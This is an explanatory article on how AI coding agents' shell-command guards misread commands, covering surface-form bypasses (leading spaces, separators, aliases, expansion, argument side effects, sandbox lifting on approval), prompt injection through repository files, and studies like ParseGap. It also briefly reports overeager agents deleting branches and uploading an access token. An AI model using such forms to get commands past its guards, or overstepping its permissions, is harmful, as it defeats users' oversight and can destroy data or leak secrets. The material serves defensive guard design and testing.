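# How the form of a command can slip past safety checks on AI tool calls, and how to place the checks so that it cannot

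## How an agent's commands are checked before they run

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or querying a database. Each action starts as a tool call, which is the model's request to software outside it. Some of these actions can destroy data or leak secrets, so developers add a guardrail, or guard, that checks a call before it runs and decides whether to allow it, ask a person or deny it.

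Many guards check a tool call by matching its text against a list of rules. The executor, the program that carries out the call, usually accepts several spellings of the same action, and a rule written for one spelling may not cover the others. An action that the owner meant to stop can then run unnoticed. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands in coding agents. Of these, 113 were for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The count includes every kind of approval bypass, not only those caused by differences in spelling.

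### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. The software around the model is called the harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each turn, the model either requests a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder, or ends the loop by writing a final answer to the user. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

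The guard checks a request before it runs. In the `ls` example, the model's output names a tool (the shell) and supplies an argument (the text `ls`). The harness extracts both, and the guard matches them against its rules. If the guard returns "allow", the harness passes the text to the executor.

For a coding agent, the executor is usually a shell, a program that takes a line of text, splits it into commands and arguments, and starts the programs named in it. The shell gives the agent access to most of what is on the machine. OpenAI compares the shell tool it introduced for its models with an older tool that ran only Python, and lists what a model can do through the shell: search text, send requests to web services, start a server, or run a program written in Go or Java. A shell also has its own grammar, with quotation marks, separators and variables. All eight coding agents in Li's tests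 pass the approved text to the shell unchanged, so the shell interprets the line only after the guard has finished checking it.

The placement of a check also matters. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, warns that checks on the user's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final output run only for the agent that writes it. Neither covers a tool call from an agent in the middle. The guide advises putting the validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

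### Allow, ask and deny

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, an allowed call runs without asking, an "ask" call always pauses, and a denied call stops outright. These verdicts come from lists. An allowlist names the commands that may run and blocks the rest, while a denylist names the commands to block and lets the rest run. Many products combine the two. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in agents that work through a terminal. Each command is checked against the denylist first, then the allowlist, and if it matches neither, a person or, in some products, a second model decides whether it runs.

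According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The harness enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. For developers who build on the same software, Anthropic lists six steps: hooks (the developer's own check scripts), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules and, last, a function in the developer's code that decides any call still unresolved.

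When a call gets an "ask", OpenAI's toolkit records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a saved state. The application collects an approval or a rejection, and the same run resumes from that state, possibly much later. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed, which means stopping the call, if the review times out.

If a pure allowlist omits a harmless command, the agent cannot use it and somebody will complain, but a harmful command missing from a denylist will run, and there may be no complaint until someone finds the damage. Chen and Lin call the denylist "a purely negative specification", one that protects only against the commands its authors thought to list. They add that a rule matches what a command looks like, whereas the command's effect on the machine is settled only when it runs.

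### Commands that nobody asked for

One reason an agent might issue a command that its user wants stopped is indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the model takes them for part of its task. For coding agents, Li names repository files, build logs and issue trackers as the usual carriers. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine and only has to get the text in front of the model.

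The success rate of injection attacks varies widely between systems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). No attempt succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic reviewer of tool calls. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access. This is one company's account of a competitor's product, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time of publication. The designer of a guard should still not count on a rate of zero. Chen and Lin's threat model assumes that the adversary can dictate the proposed command and knows the full denylist, since projects often keep the list in the same repository as the code.

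### One action, many surface forms

The surface form of an action is the exact string of characters used to write it. Most actions have many surface forms, because command-line tools were developed for people typing. These tools accept variations such as extra spaces, options in a different order, short and long names for the same option, a program's bare name or its full path, and several commands on one line. Anthropic says that a Claude Code rule matches the command text after some tidying, misses the same program invoked in a different form, and therefore "isn't a security boundary around the program".

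Different commands often have the same effect. This is a separate problem from one command having several spellings, and normalising the spelling does not solve it. Chen and Lin studied it for file operations, using 1,709 denylists from GitHub, and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block what they aimed to block. Completing a list took 217 additional commands on average. Their argument assumes that the guard matches every rule flawlessly, so differences in spelling can cause further failures.

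This can happen without an attacker, because models vary their commands unprompted, most often by changing directory first with `cd`. In 12 ordinary runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, Li found that all 345 shell commands began with `cd`, followed by `&&`, which joins it to the main command. In another of Li's experiments, a model twice put a requested command inside a wrapper, a command that runs another command. In that case the variation happened to help, because the guard did not recognise the wrapped form and held it for approval.

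Agents' habit of starting lines with `cd` causes problems for a guard that judges a line by its opening. If `cd` is on the allowlist, any command chained after it may run unchecked; if it isn't, every such line waits for a person's approval. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have described both problems. In the forum thread *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a user who keeps infrastructure files in a subfolder says the agent learned to prefix each command with a move into it, so allowing `cd` was risky even though it seemed harmless. In *Cursor not honoring command allowlist*, another user reports removing `cd` from the list and then having to approve every command, though a reply there says Cursor had fixed this fault long before. Claude Code and Junie, the coding agent from JetBrains, split a chained line and require every part to be allowed, which solves this particular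 problem.

### A notes tool with six ways to delete

Suppose an agent manages a user's notes through a tool with three commands: `list`, `show NAME` and `delete NAME`. The user wants to approve every deletion.

The executor is designed to accept commands in many forms. It trims spaces at either end of a command, ignores the case of the verb, and accepts `remove` as another word for `delete`. A semicolon separates two commands on one line. The `show` command has an option, `show NAME to=OTHER`, that overwrites another note with the displayed one. If a line is a plain sentence instead of a command, a language model inside the tool turns it into a command.

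The guard is a single rule. It asks for approval when the raw line starts with the seven characters `delete ` (the last of them a space) and lets every other line run. Here are six lines that all delete the note "plan", with ␣ marking a leading space:

| Line | Guard | Why the note disappears |
|---|---|---|
| `delete plan` | asks | the plain command, which runs once the user approves |
| `␣delete plan` | lets it run | the executor trims the space |
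| `Delete plan` | lets it run | the executor ignores the capital |
| `remove plan` | lets it run | the executor treats the alias as `delete` |
| `show plan; delete plan` | lets it run | the executor splits at the semicolon and runs both commands |
| `Please get rid of the note called plan` | lets it run | the model in the tool translates the sentence into `delete plan` |

The guard catches only the first of the six commands. Neither the rule nor the executor has a bug in the ordinary sense, since both do what they were written to do. The guard misses the other five because the rule matches a particular string, while the user cares about whether the command deletes something.

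Some of the six lines are harder to handle than others. A programmer could deal with the space and the capital in a line of code. Handling the alias means building the executor's vocabulary into the guard, and handling the semicolon means adding the executor's grammar. The sentence is the hardest because its meaning is fixed only after another model has interpreted it. The table omits the `to=` option because it overwrites a note instead of deleting one, though the note's original contents are still lost.

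### False allow and false block

A guard can make two kinds of error. A false allow lets a prohibited action through, which in the notes example is any deletion that runs without approval. A false block stops a permitted action.

When a check wrongly allows an action, the harm is whatever the action does, and some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models rather than attackers. A rule that fails silently does further harm because its owner assumes that no prompt means nothing needed approval.

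False blocks can keep an agent from finishing harmless tasks. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent harmless shell tasks, with up to five turns for each, and placed different guards between the agent and the shell. The agent solved 65.33% of the tasks with no guard, but only 49.33% with Granite Guardian, a general content-safety model from IBM that was not designed for shell commands and that issued 529 refusals. The shell-specific guard introduced in the paper refused four times and did not change the success rate. False blocks do less harm when the agent can try another route. Anthropic estimates that a false block in Claude Code's automatic mode leads to a single retry, and the harness escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

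If the guard asks the user instead of refusing, too many needless prompts can lead the user to approve dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The absolute numbers deserve some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. These caveats do less to explain the decline over a session. Some users stop reviewing commands altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

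Tuning a guard to wrongly block fewer actions usually makes it miss more of those it should stop, and vice versa. The fast first stage of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of only 52 overeager actions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

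The notes guard's five misses occur because it fails to recognise a deletion, not because of any such trade-off. Making the guard stricter without improving how it reads commands helps only a little. A rule that holds every line containing the lower-case word "delete" catches three of the six forms, but it also stops `show delete-later`, a harmless command that displays a note named "delete-later". A guard that first reduced each line to the command the executor will run could cut both missed deletions and false alarms.

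## What it means for a check and an executor to read a command differently

The guard on the notes tool has two faults. It lets through deletions that the user wanted to approve first, and it gives different verdicts on commands that do the same thing. These faults often appear together, but a guard can have one without the other, and a tester has to look for each in a different way.

### Soundness and form-invariance

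Let *s* be the text of a tool call and σ the state of the machine when the call runs, including its files and settings. Eff(*s*, σ) is the set of effects the executor produces by running *s* in that state. A policy divides effects into permitted and prohibited. The policy for the notes tool prohibits only deleting a note without the user's approval.

A guard is *sound* if, whenever it allows *s*, Eff(*s*, σ) contains no prohibited effect in any state σ in which the call could run. A verdict of "ask" or "deny" cannot break soundness, because the guard has not itself allowed the call.

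A guard is *form-invariant* if it returns the same verdict for any two texts *s* and *t* that have the same effects in every state, meaning Eff(*s*, σ) = Eff(*t*, σ) for all σ.

Neither property implies the other, as five possible guards for the notes tool show:

| Guard | Sound? | Form-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| allows every line | no, `delete plan` runs | yes, every line gets the same verdict |
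| allows the exact line `list` and asks about everything else | yes | no, `LIST` does the same thing but has to wait |
| asks only if the line starts with `delete ` | no | no |
| asks about every line | yes | yes |
| works out which command the executor will run, and asks if it deletes a note | yes | yes |

A guard that allows every command is form-invariant, since its decision never depends on how a command is written, but it provides no protection. A guard that allows only the exact text `list` is safe, but it makes the user approve `LIST`, a harmless command, because of the capitals.

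Asking about every line satisfies both definitions but makes the tool tiresome to use, so an owner needs a further requirement. Research on runtime enforcement, which studies programs that police other programs as they run, calls this requirement transparency, meaning that enforcement must leave valid executions unaltered. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) credits Ligatti and colleagues with pairing it with soundness. For a guard on tool calls, transparency means no false blocks. A guard can always achieve soundness by giving up some transparency. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard, verified with the Lean proof assistant, that stops any call whose effect it cannot determine. It stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands.

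Form-invariance alone does not prevent prohibited effects, but it makes soundness much easier to achieve. Suppose every action has one canonical spelling, and the guard never allows a canonical spelling that has a prohibited effect. If the guard is also form-invariant, it gives every other spelling of an action the same verdict as the canonical one, so it is sound for all spellings. An owner can write and test rules for only a few spellings of each action, and form-invariance extends the result to the rest.

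A tester can check form-invariance without a policy, by giving a guard two equivalent texts and comparing the verdicts. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards this way and warns that "stable is not exactly invariant". Testing soundness takes more work because the tester needs a policy and a record of what each command did.

### What counts as the same effect

What counts as form-invariance depends on how finely we describe effects. Li's ParseGap framework records every program a command launches, with its arguments, and every lasting change to the files it monitors. Under that description, two different programs that delete the same file have different effects, so a form-invariant guard may treat them differently. If only changes to files count, the effects are the same, and a form-invariant guard must also treat the substitute commands that Chen and Lin used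 to defeat denylists like the commands they replace. It makes sense to describe effects in the terms the policy uses. For the notes tool, that means which notes exist and what they contain.

The same text can also have different effects in different states. For example, `delete plan` does nothing if there is no note called "plan". *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) therefore tests whether a guard makes the same decision for different spellings with the same effect, and different decisions for the same spelling when its effects differ. The second test requires facts that are not in the text. In tests of *LEANGUARD* on simulated customer-service tasks, the guard allowed 18 activations of mobile roaming because the simulator reported that the phone line was abroad. A judge that reviewed the runs flagged those calls without taking that evidence into account. A guard that receives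 only the text must either hold every command that could do harm in some state or miss the cases where it does harm.

### Parse, decide, then pass on the original text

Li gives a formal model of how coding agents check shell commands, under the name "parse-then-shell gate". The gate *G* has a parser, a set of rules and a confinement setting. When a command string *s* arrives, three things happen:

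1. The parser turns *s* into a list of simple commands, parse(*s*).
2. The rules return a verdict on that list, so the verdict is rules(parse(*s*)), which is allow, ask or deny.
3. If the verdict is "allow", the gate passes *s* itself to a shell, under whatever sandbox setting the gate has selected. A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on what a running program can touch.

The rules check parse(*s*), but the shell splits *s* again by its own grammar, and nothing in the design ensures that the two lists match. The notes guard is a crude example because its "parser" returns only the first seven characters of the line.

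In this model, an input is *active* if running it produces at least one prohibited effect. The gate fails when it allows an active input, and each such failure, called a *violation*, is a counterexample to soundness. Testing only active inputs keeps garbled commands that do nothing from distorting the failure rate.

Security researchers have long known about this kind of gap. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) cites Su and Wassermann's account of command injection in web applications, where the application treats a user's input as plain characters and a later interpreter treats it as commands. A web developer can often close the gap by making sure the input stays data. A guard on an agent's shell calls cannot do this because those calls are meant to be commands, so it has to work out what each command does.

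### The three boundaries

Li sorts violations by the point at which the guard's verdict parts from the effects. One violation can belong to more than one boundary.

Parse divergence occurs when the guard and the shell split the same text into different commands or words, and the guard allows the text because of that difference. In the notes tool, a guard that doesn't treat semicolons as separators reads `show plan; delete plan` as one harmless `show` command, but the executor reads it as two commands. In Li's tests, two agents relied on the same open-source parser, and a fault in it hid a second command from both. Replacing text matching with a proper parser therefore doesn't guarantee that the guard will parse commands as the shell does, and a fault in a shared parser spreads to every product built on it.

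For simple grammars, a program can determine in advance whether two parsers will ever interpret the same input differently. *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves this for rules that split text into tokens, provided the rules are regular, which roughly means they don't need to keep track of nesting. The method either proves that two sets of rules split every input the same way or produces an input that they split differently. Shell commands can contain other commands nested to any depth, so this kind of proof can cover only part of how a shell processes a line.

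At the second boundary, the guard and the shell parse the line into the same commands and words, but the arguments make a program on the allowlist do something prohibited. Li also puts output redirections and environment variables set on the command line here. Suppose the owner of the notes tool wants to approve any command that destroys a note's contents before it runs, and has put `show` on the allowlist as a command that only reads. The line `show plan to=budget` then overwrites the note "budget". The guard parses the line correctly but allows it because it has no information about what `to=` does. An early prototype of ShellPlan, the defence Li proposes in the same paper, had no specifications of what arguments do, and it allowed 32 of 55 test cases of this kind.

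At the third boundary, approval weakens the sandbox. Li counts a violation when a command, run under the sandbox setting that the gate selected, does something prohibited that the user's chosen setting would have prevented. Suppose the notes tool has a read-only lock that it lifts for any command the guard approves. With the lock on, `show plan to=budget` fails and leaves the note intact. If the guard approves the command as a harmless `show`, the tool lifts the lock and the command overwrites the note. A sandbox is useful because it still works when the guard is wrong, but this design removes that protection whenever the guard approves a harmful command.

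### What ParseGap found in eight coding agents

Li tested Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in versions from November 2026. Li took the unmodified checking code from each product and recorded its verdict on each command. Li also ran each command separately in Bash, the most common shell on Linux, inside a container with no network. Monitors logged the programs it launched and compared the files before and after. The main policy, called read-only, permitted only a list of programs that inspect files and prohibited any lasting change to the files.

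Six sets of attacks yielded 4,174 active cases. The table gives the lowest and highest share that any of the eight checkers allowed under the read-only policy.

| Test set | Active cases | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| attacks from published advisories | 33 | 6.1% to 63.6% |
| combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 1.5% to 55.8% |
| adversarial templates | 968 | 0.9% to 45.9% |
| automatically mutated commands | 2,685 | 3.6% to 48.7% |
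| side effects of inspection programs' arguments | 55 | 16.4% to 85.5% |
| changes to files in the workspace | 28 | 14.3% to 96.4% |

The products differ far more in how they parse commands than in how they handle arguments. On the combinations of shell syntax, five of the eight products allowed 4% or less and the other three allowed at least 44%, so careful parsing evidently helps a great deal. On the argument cases, six of the eight allowed more than 70%, including some that did well on syntax. One product had fifteen handwritten checks for particular programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 argument cases.

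Li reduced the violations to 17 root causes by merging variants that exercised the same decision path. Fifteen are enforcement defects. Seven of these are parse divergences, five concern arguments, environment variables or redirections, and in one, a command loses its sandbox when it is approved. The remaining two defects fall outside the three boundaries. In one, a lower-authority rule overrides the checker's correct verdict, and in the other, a classifier of dangerous commands misses many of them. The other two root causes are permissive defaults for unattended use, in which the product runs commands freely by design. Counting these as defects would overstate how often the checkers misread commands.

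The stricter checkers interrupted more harmless work. On a separate set of everyday commands, the two checkers that wrongly allowed the fewest commands let through only 2 of the 316 that were not read-only, but they interrupted 17% and 23% of the 161 harmless ones. The five products that interrupted fewer than 4% of the harmless commands let through between 12 and 219 of the 316. Li could not match the settings of the product that let through 219 to the common policy.

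Li then ran the complete products with two language models, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash, and told the models which commands to issue. A prohibited effect occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model. In 14 of them, the tester had configured rules to restrict the agent. The other two involved Continue, whose unattended mode allows shell commands by default. In 56 control trials, the guards allowed and stopped what they should, so they were switched on and working.

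### How far to trust these numbers

ParseGap is a preprint with one author, who also proposes a defence and tests it on the same attack sets. The percentages measure how checkers handle inputs chosen to break them, not the chance that an ordinary command slips through. The live trials were meant to show that the effects were possible, so Li instructed the models directly and did not estimate how often attackers achieve them. Li also excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and ran everything on Linux with a single version of Bash.

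The study leaves out confidentiality. A command that reads a secret file outside the project and changes nothing doesn't count as a violation, although leaked secrets are among the main reasons to have a guard. For an owner who worries about leaks, the measured failure rates are too low by an unknown amount.

The evidence that these gaps exist is much stronger than the evidence for any of the rates. One violation is enough to show that a checker is unsound under the stated policy, and Li recorded violations in all eight. Li reported the new defects privately on 22 November 2026 under a 90-day disclosure window, which runs to about 20 February 2027. Outsiders cannot yet repeat all of the work because Li is withholding the exact inputs until patches are available. The preprint reports no fixes, and fixes are unlikely for Roo Code and Continue, whose maintainers had already archived them. Users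 of the tested versions are safer assuming that the defects are still open until a vendor announces a fix.

### What the advisory counts add

Public advisories are evidence independent of Li's test sets. Of the 171 approval-bypass advisories in Li's count, 58 concern ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, and the other 113 concern OpenClaw.

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories, filed from 31 January to 15 April 2026, by the part of the software they affect. They assigned 77 to the component that checks shell commands against an allowlist. That figure is of similar size to Li's 113, but the two counts use different categories and periods, so they don't exactly confirm each other. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the concentration of advisories in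 that component to one mistaken premise, that a program can tell what a command is by analysing its text. Researchers had found many unrelated ways to make that premise fail.

OpenClaw has nearly twice as many of these advisories as the ten mainstream agents combined, but this is weak evidence that its guard is worse. Advisory counts rise with the number of people looking, so a product with few advisories may have had less scrutiny. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks and drew many security researchers, and a single coordinated audit produced its first 73 advisories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that the total across all parts of the software had reached 602 by 15 May.

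### Problems that need a different repair

A harmful command can get past a guard that has understood it correctly, and work on the guard's parser will not help then.

An attack may need both a prompt injection, which makes the agent propose a harmful command, and a misreading, which lets the command past the guard. In one of Li's experiments, a project's README file carried instructions intended to make two coding agents issue harmful commands. All nine attempts produced the intended effect with gpt-5.6-luna, but only three of nine did with deepseek-v4.1-flash. The guards were the same, so the difference came from the models. Jing leaves out the origin of a command entirely, on the grounds that a gate judges the action and not the intent. Eliminating injection would still leave a guard that misreads commands, and a guard that read every command correctly would still let an injected one run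 if the policy permitted what it does.

Sometimes the policy doesn't cover the action. *LEANGUARD* audited 88 simulated episodes that a judge had flagged even though the guard had admitted every call in them. Some involved requirements missing from the guard's policy, such as a limit on the total data a customer could add to a phone plan. The guard had not misread those calls, and the remedy is to add the missing rule.

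A file can also change between the check and the run. The guard and the executor then read the command the same way, but a command that was harmless in state σ, when the guard checked it, may be harmful in state σ′, when it runs. Rewriting the command in a standard form cannot prevent this. Jing's gate ties each approval to the file's identity on disk and a fingerprint of its contents, and the approval works only once. If someone swaps the file, the approval no longer matches.

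Talking a model out of a refusal is also different, because the model refuses before there is any tool call to check. In nine of the twelve live trials with deepseek-v4.1-flash where Li saw no prohibited effect, the model declined to issue any shell command. Persuading it to comply would have sent the command to the guard, but would not have made the guard any more or less likely to interpret it correctly.

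### Borderline cases

`show plan to=budget` can expose either a policy gap or a misreading. If the owner asked only to approve deletions, an overwrite breaks no rule, and the guard is sound with respect to a policy the owner may later regret. If the owner asked to approve any loss of a note's contents, the same command is a violation at the argument boundary. Nobody can classify the failure until the owner has said what the guard is supposed to prevent, and a list of forbidden words is not enough to establish that.

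The alias `remove` fits none of Li's three boundaries. The guard and the executor split `remove plan` into the same two words, and the argument is harmless. The owner's policy covers deletions, but the guard's rule omits `remove`, one of the verbs that perform them. This is a very small example of the incomplete denylist that Chen and Lin measured. The omission still breaks both soundness and form-invariance, so those two properties catch failures that Li's boundaries leave out. The notes tool has a fixed set of aliases, so its developer could translate them all before the check, but a shell has no complete list of the programs that can delete a file.

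When a guard is itself a language model, it is hard to distinguish misreading from persuasion. Suppose the notes tool ignored comments, and a line that deletes a note carried a comment claiming that the user had already agreed. The line has the same effect with or without the comment, so a guard that changes its verdict because of the comment is not form-invariant. But the guard may have correctly identified the deletion and accepted the claim as true. Removing the comment before the check would help in either case, so the distinction matters less here than it does for the alias.

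Test commands are harder to check because they execute whatever code the project contains, including code the agent just wrote. Many owners let an agent run them without asking. The command can be read only one way, and rewriting it won't reveal what it does. If the agent edited the code before the check, the owner has allowed arbitrary code to run, perhaps without realising it. An edit after the check but before the run is a change between check and use. Li excludes programs of this sort from ShellPlan's guarantee about effects. An owner who allows them has to rely on the sandbox for protection.

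The most contested case is the link between approval and the sandbox in Codex, which OpenAI documents as intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Rules* says that an "allow" rule runs the matching command outside the sandbox without prompting. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI using such rules itself so that common harmless commands run this way. On this view, a user who writes an "allow" rule has asked for the exception. But *Sandbox* calls sandboxing and approvals "different controls that work together", and says that in read-only mode Codex cannot edit files without approval. A user who selects that mode and then allows a few inspection programs to avoid some prompts could reasonably expect their files to stay unchanged.

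Li counts the behaviour as a defect because the test compares the result with the sandbox mode the user selected, not with the manual. The measurements support that choice. With the read-only sandbox on and no "allow" rules, none of the 55 argument cases made a lasting change to a file. With the rules in place, Codex approved 39 of the 55, and approval exempted them from the sandbox. Li inferred the 39 from the checker's verdicts and confirmed in ten live trials that the sandbox was missing. OpenAI's documentation shows that the design is deliberate, but that doesn't make it safe, because the rule matches only the beginning of a command and the exemption covers all the arguments that follow.

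## Whitespace, quoting, encoding and command separators

The notes guard missed `␣delete plan` because it included the leading space in its comparison, while the executor discards that space. Many false allows arise at this stage, when the guard is only comparing text and the meaning of the command and its options doesn't yet matter.

### Missed matches and mistaken matches

A shell ignores a space at the start of a line. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the chapter of the POSIX standard on how a shell reads its input, specifies that an unquoted space or tab ends any word before it and is then discarded. `ls` and `␣ls` are therefore the same command, but a guard that compares raw text treats them as different.

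The effect of an extra space depends on what the guard does with text that matches no rule. A pure denylist lets unmatched text run, so a space that prevents a match lets a prohibited command through, and the guard fails open. An allowlist holds unmatched text for a person to review, so an extra space in a permitted command only causes a needless prompt, and the guard fails closed.

Separators have the opposite effect. Suppose an allowlist lets through any line that starts with `ls`. The guard allows `ls; echo hello` as one harmless command, but the shell runs two. The allowlist fails open because it accepts a match it should reject. A denylist that checks only the start of the line also misses the second command.

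This table uses the notes tool to show all four combinations. The denylist holds back lines that start with `delete `. The allowlist lets lines that start with `show ` run and requires confirmation for the rest.

| Line | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| `␣delete plan` | no match, so the note is deleted | no match, so a person is asked |
| `␣show plan` | no match, so it runs, harmlessly | no match, so a person is asked needlessly |
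| `show plan; delete plan` | no match, so the note is deleted | match, so the note is deleted |
| `show plan` | no match, so it runs | match, so it runs |

An attacker therefore wants a command that avoids matching the denylist but matches the allowlist. If a product uses both lists and sends unmatched commands to a reviewer, adding a leading space to a denylisted command only gets it sent to the reviewer instead of refused outright.

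POSIX has more separators than the semicolon, and they don't all behave alike:

- A semicolon or a line break runs the commands one after another.
- `&` starts the first command in the background and moves on without waiting.
- `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeded, and `||` only if it failed.
- A single vertical bar runs both commands and feeds the output of the first into the second.

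When commands are joined by `&&` or `||`, whether a later one runs depends on whether earlier ones succeed. A guard cannot determine this from the text, so it has to check every command as though it will run. It also must not split the line at quoted separators. `echo "ls; ls"` is one command that prints `ls; ls`, and splitting it at the semicolon produces two fragments that the shell never runs.

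### The order in which a shell reads a line

The standard sets out the reading of a line as a sequence of steps:

1. The shell breaks the input into tokens, which are words and operators such as `;`. It keeps quotation marks in the tokens for now. If a word is an alias, a user-defined abbreviation, the shell substitutes the full text and continues reading from there.
2. It groups the tokens into commands.
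3. It expands each word. It replaces `~` with the user's home folder, `$name` with the value of a variable, `$(command)` with the output of that command, and arithmetic with its result.
4. It splits the unquoted results of those replacements into separate fields, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks.
5. It replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
6. It removes the quotation marks.
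7. It carries out redirections, which send output to a file or take input from one, and then runs the command.

Take the line `␣echo "in $dirs" *.txt; ls $dirs`, in a folder that contains `a.txt` and `b.txt`, with the variable `dirs` set to `old new`.

| Step | What the shell has |
|---|---|
| tokens | `echo`, `"in $dirs"`, `*.txt`, `;`, `ls`, `$dirs` |
| commands | `echo` followed by two words, then `ls` followed by one |
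| expansion | `"in $dirs"` becomes `"in old new"`, and `$dirs` becomes `old new` |
| field splitting | the unquoted `old new` becomes two fields, and the quoted text stays whole |
| file names | `*.txt` becomes `a.txt` and `b.txt` |
| quote removal | `"in old new"` becomes `in old new` |

`echo` gets three arguments and `ls` gets two. The table simplifies the order of these steps, since the shell expands the second command only after the first has finished.

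### Where the text stops describing the command

A check that compares the raw text can go wrong because the shell drops spaces in its first step and quotation marks in its sixth. For example, `"ls"` and `ls` run the same program. The GNU Bash manual notes that the option `-d''` reaches the program as `-d`. The shell also removes a backslash at the end of a line along with the line break, joining the two halves of a split word. A guard can handle all of these cases by applying the shell's own rules, because the text contains all the information it needs.

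Expansion is harder to check because its result depends on the state of the machine, σ in the earlier definitions. The text `ls $dirs` doesn't show which folders the command will list. Even the command name can come from an expansion. Under the standard, the shell expands the first word that isn't a variable assignment or a redirection, then takes the first resulting field as the command name. In `$tool notes`, if the variable holds `ls`, the shell runs `ls`. If the variable is empty, the word vanishes and the shell tries to run a command called `notes`. From this step on, a text match covers only a template for a command, so the guard needs either the missing values or a rule that holds such lines.

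Expansion can also run commands. For `echo $(ls)`, the shell runs `ls` first and gives its output to `echo`, so if a guard has approved only `echo`, `ls` runs without approval. Double quotation marks still allow this, but single ones prevent it, so `echo '$(ls)'` prints the text `$(ls)`.

The standard lets shells add another kind of expansion, which turns one word into several before all other expansions take place, and it leaves the details to each shell. A guard that follows the standard exactly can therefore still misread a line that Bash or zsh will expand further. A shell reading a script also runs each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens, so an earlier line can change how the shell reads a later one.

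What a bare `ls` runs depends on how the shell is set up. The shell looks for a function named `ls` before it searches the folders listed in the variable `PATH`, where it runs the first match. An "allow" rule for `ls` is therefore reliable only if nobody has tampered with the shell's functions, `PATH` or the contents of those folders.

### Three patched flaws

Three advisories from 2025 describe gaps of this kind in widely used coding agents. The CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of security flaws.

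- MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) attributes a bypass of Claude Code's read-only validation to errors in parsing shell commands, related to field splitting and short options, and version 1.0.93 fixed it.
- According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54377* (2025), Roo Code did not validate line breaks, so its allowlist might consider only the first line of a command, and version 3.23.19 fixed this.
- HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports that Cursor's allowlist mishandled one of the shell's expansions from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0 fixed it.

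None of the three advisories reports a real attack. The catalogue entries for the Claude Code and Roo Code flaws record that a proof of concept existed. Exploiting the Claude Code and Cursor flaws also relies on prompt injection, according to MITRE and the catalogue entry reproduced by Intruder.

### Equivalent characters

Tools that don't use a shell have the same problem with names. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows the same text to be written in more than one way. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a combining accent. The two forms look the same on screen, but they don't match if a program compares their stored values.

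The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), known as Annex 15, defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser, and covers characters that may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9. The annex defines four normalisation forms:

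| Form | Equivalence it removes | How it writes é |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | letter and accent separately |
| NFC | canonical | one character |
| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | letter and accent separately |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | one character |

Two strings with the same NFC form are canonically equivalent, and the Unicode Consortium advises programs always to treat such strings as equal. Suppose the owner of the notes tool wants to approve any command that touches the note "café" before it runs, and the tool normalises names before looking them up. If the guard doesn't normalise them too, a command that spells the name with the accent as a separate character gets past the rule and still reaches the note.

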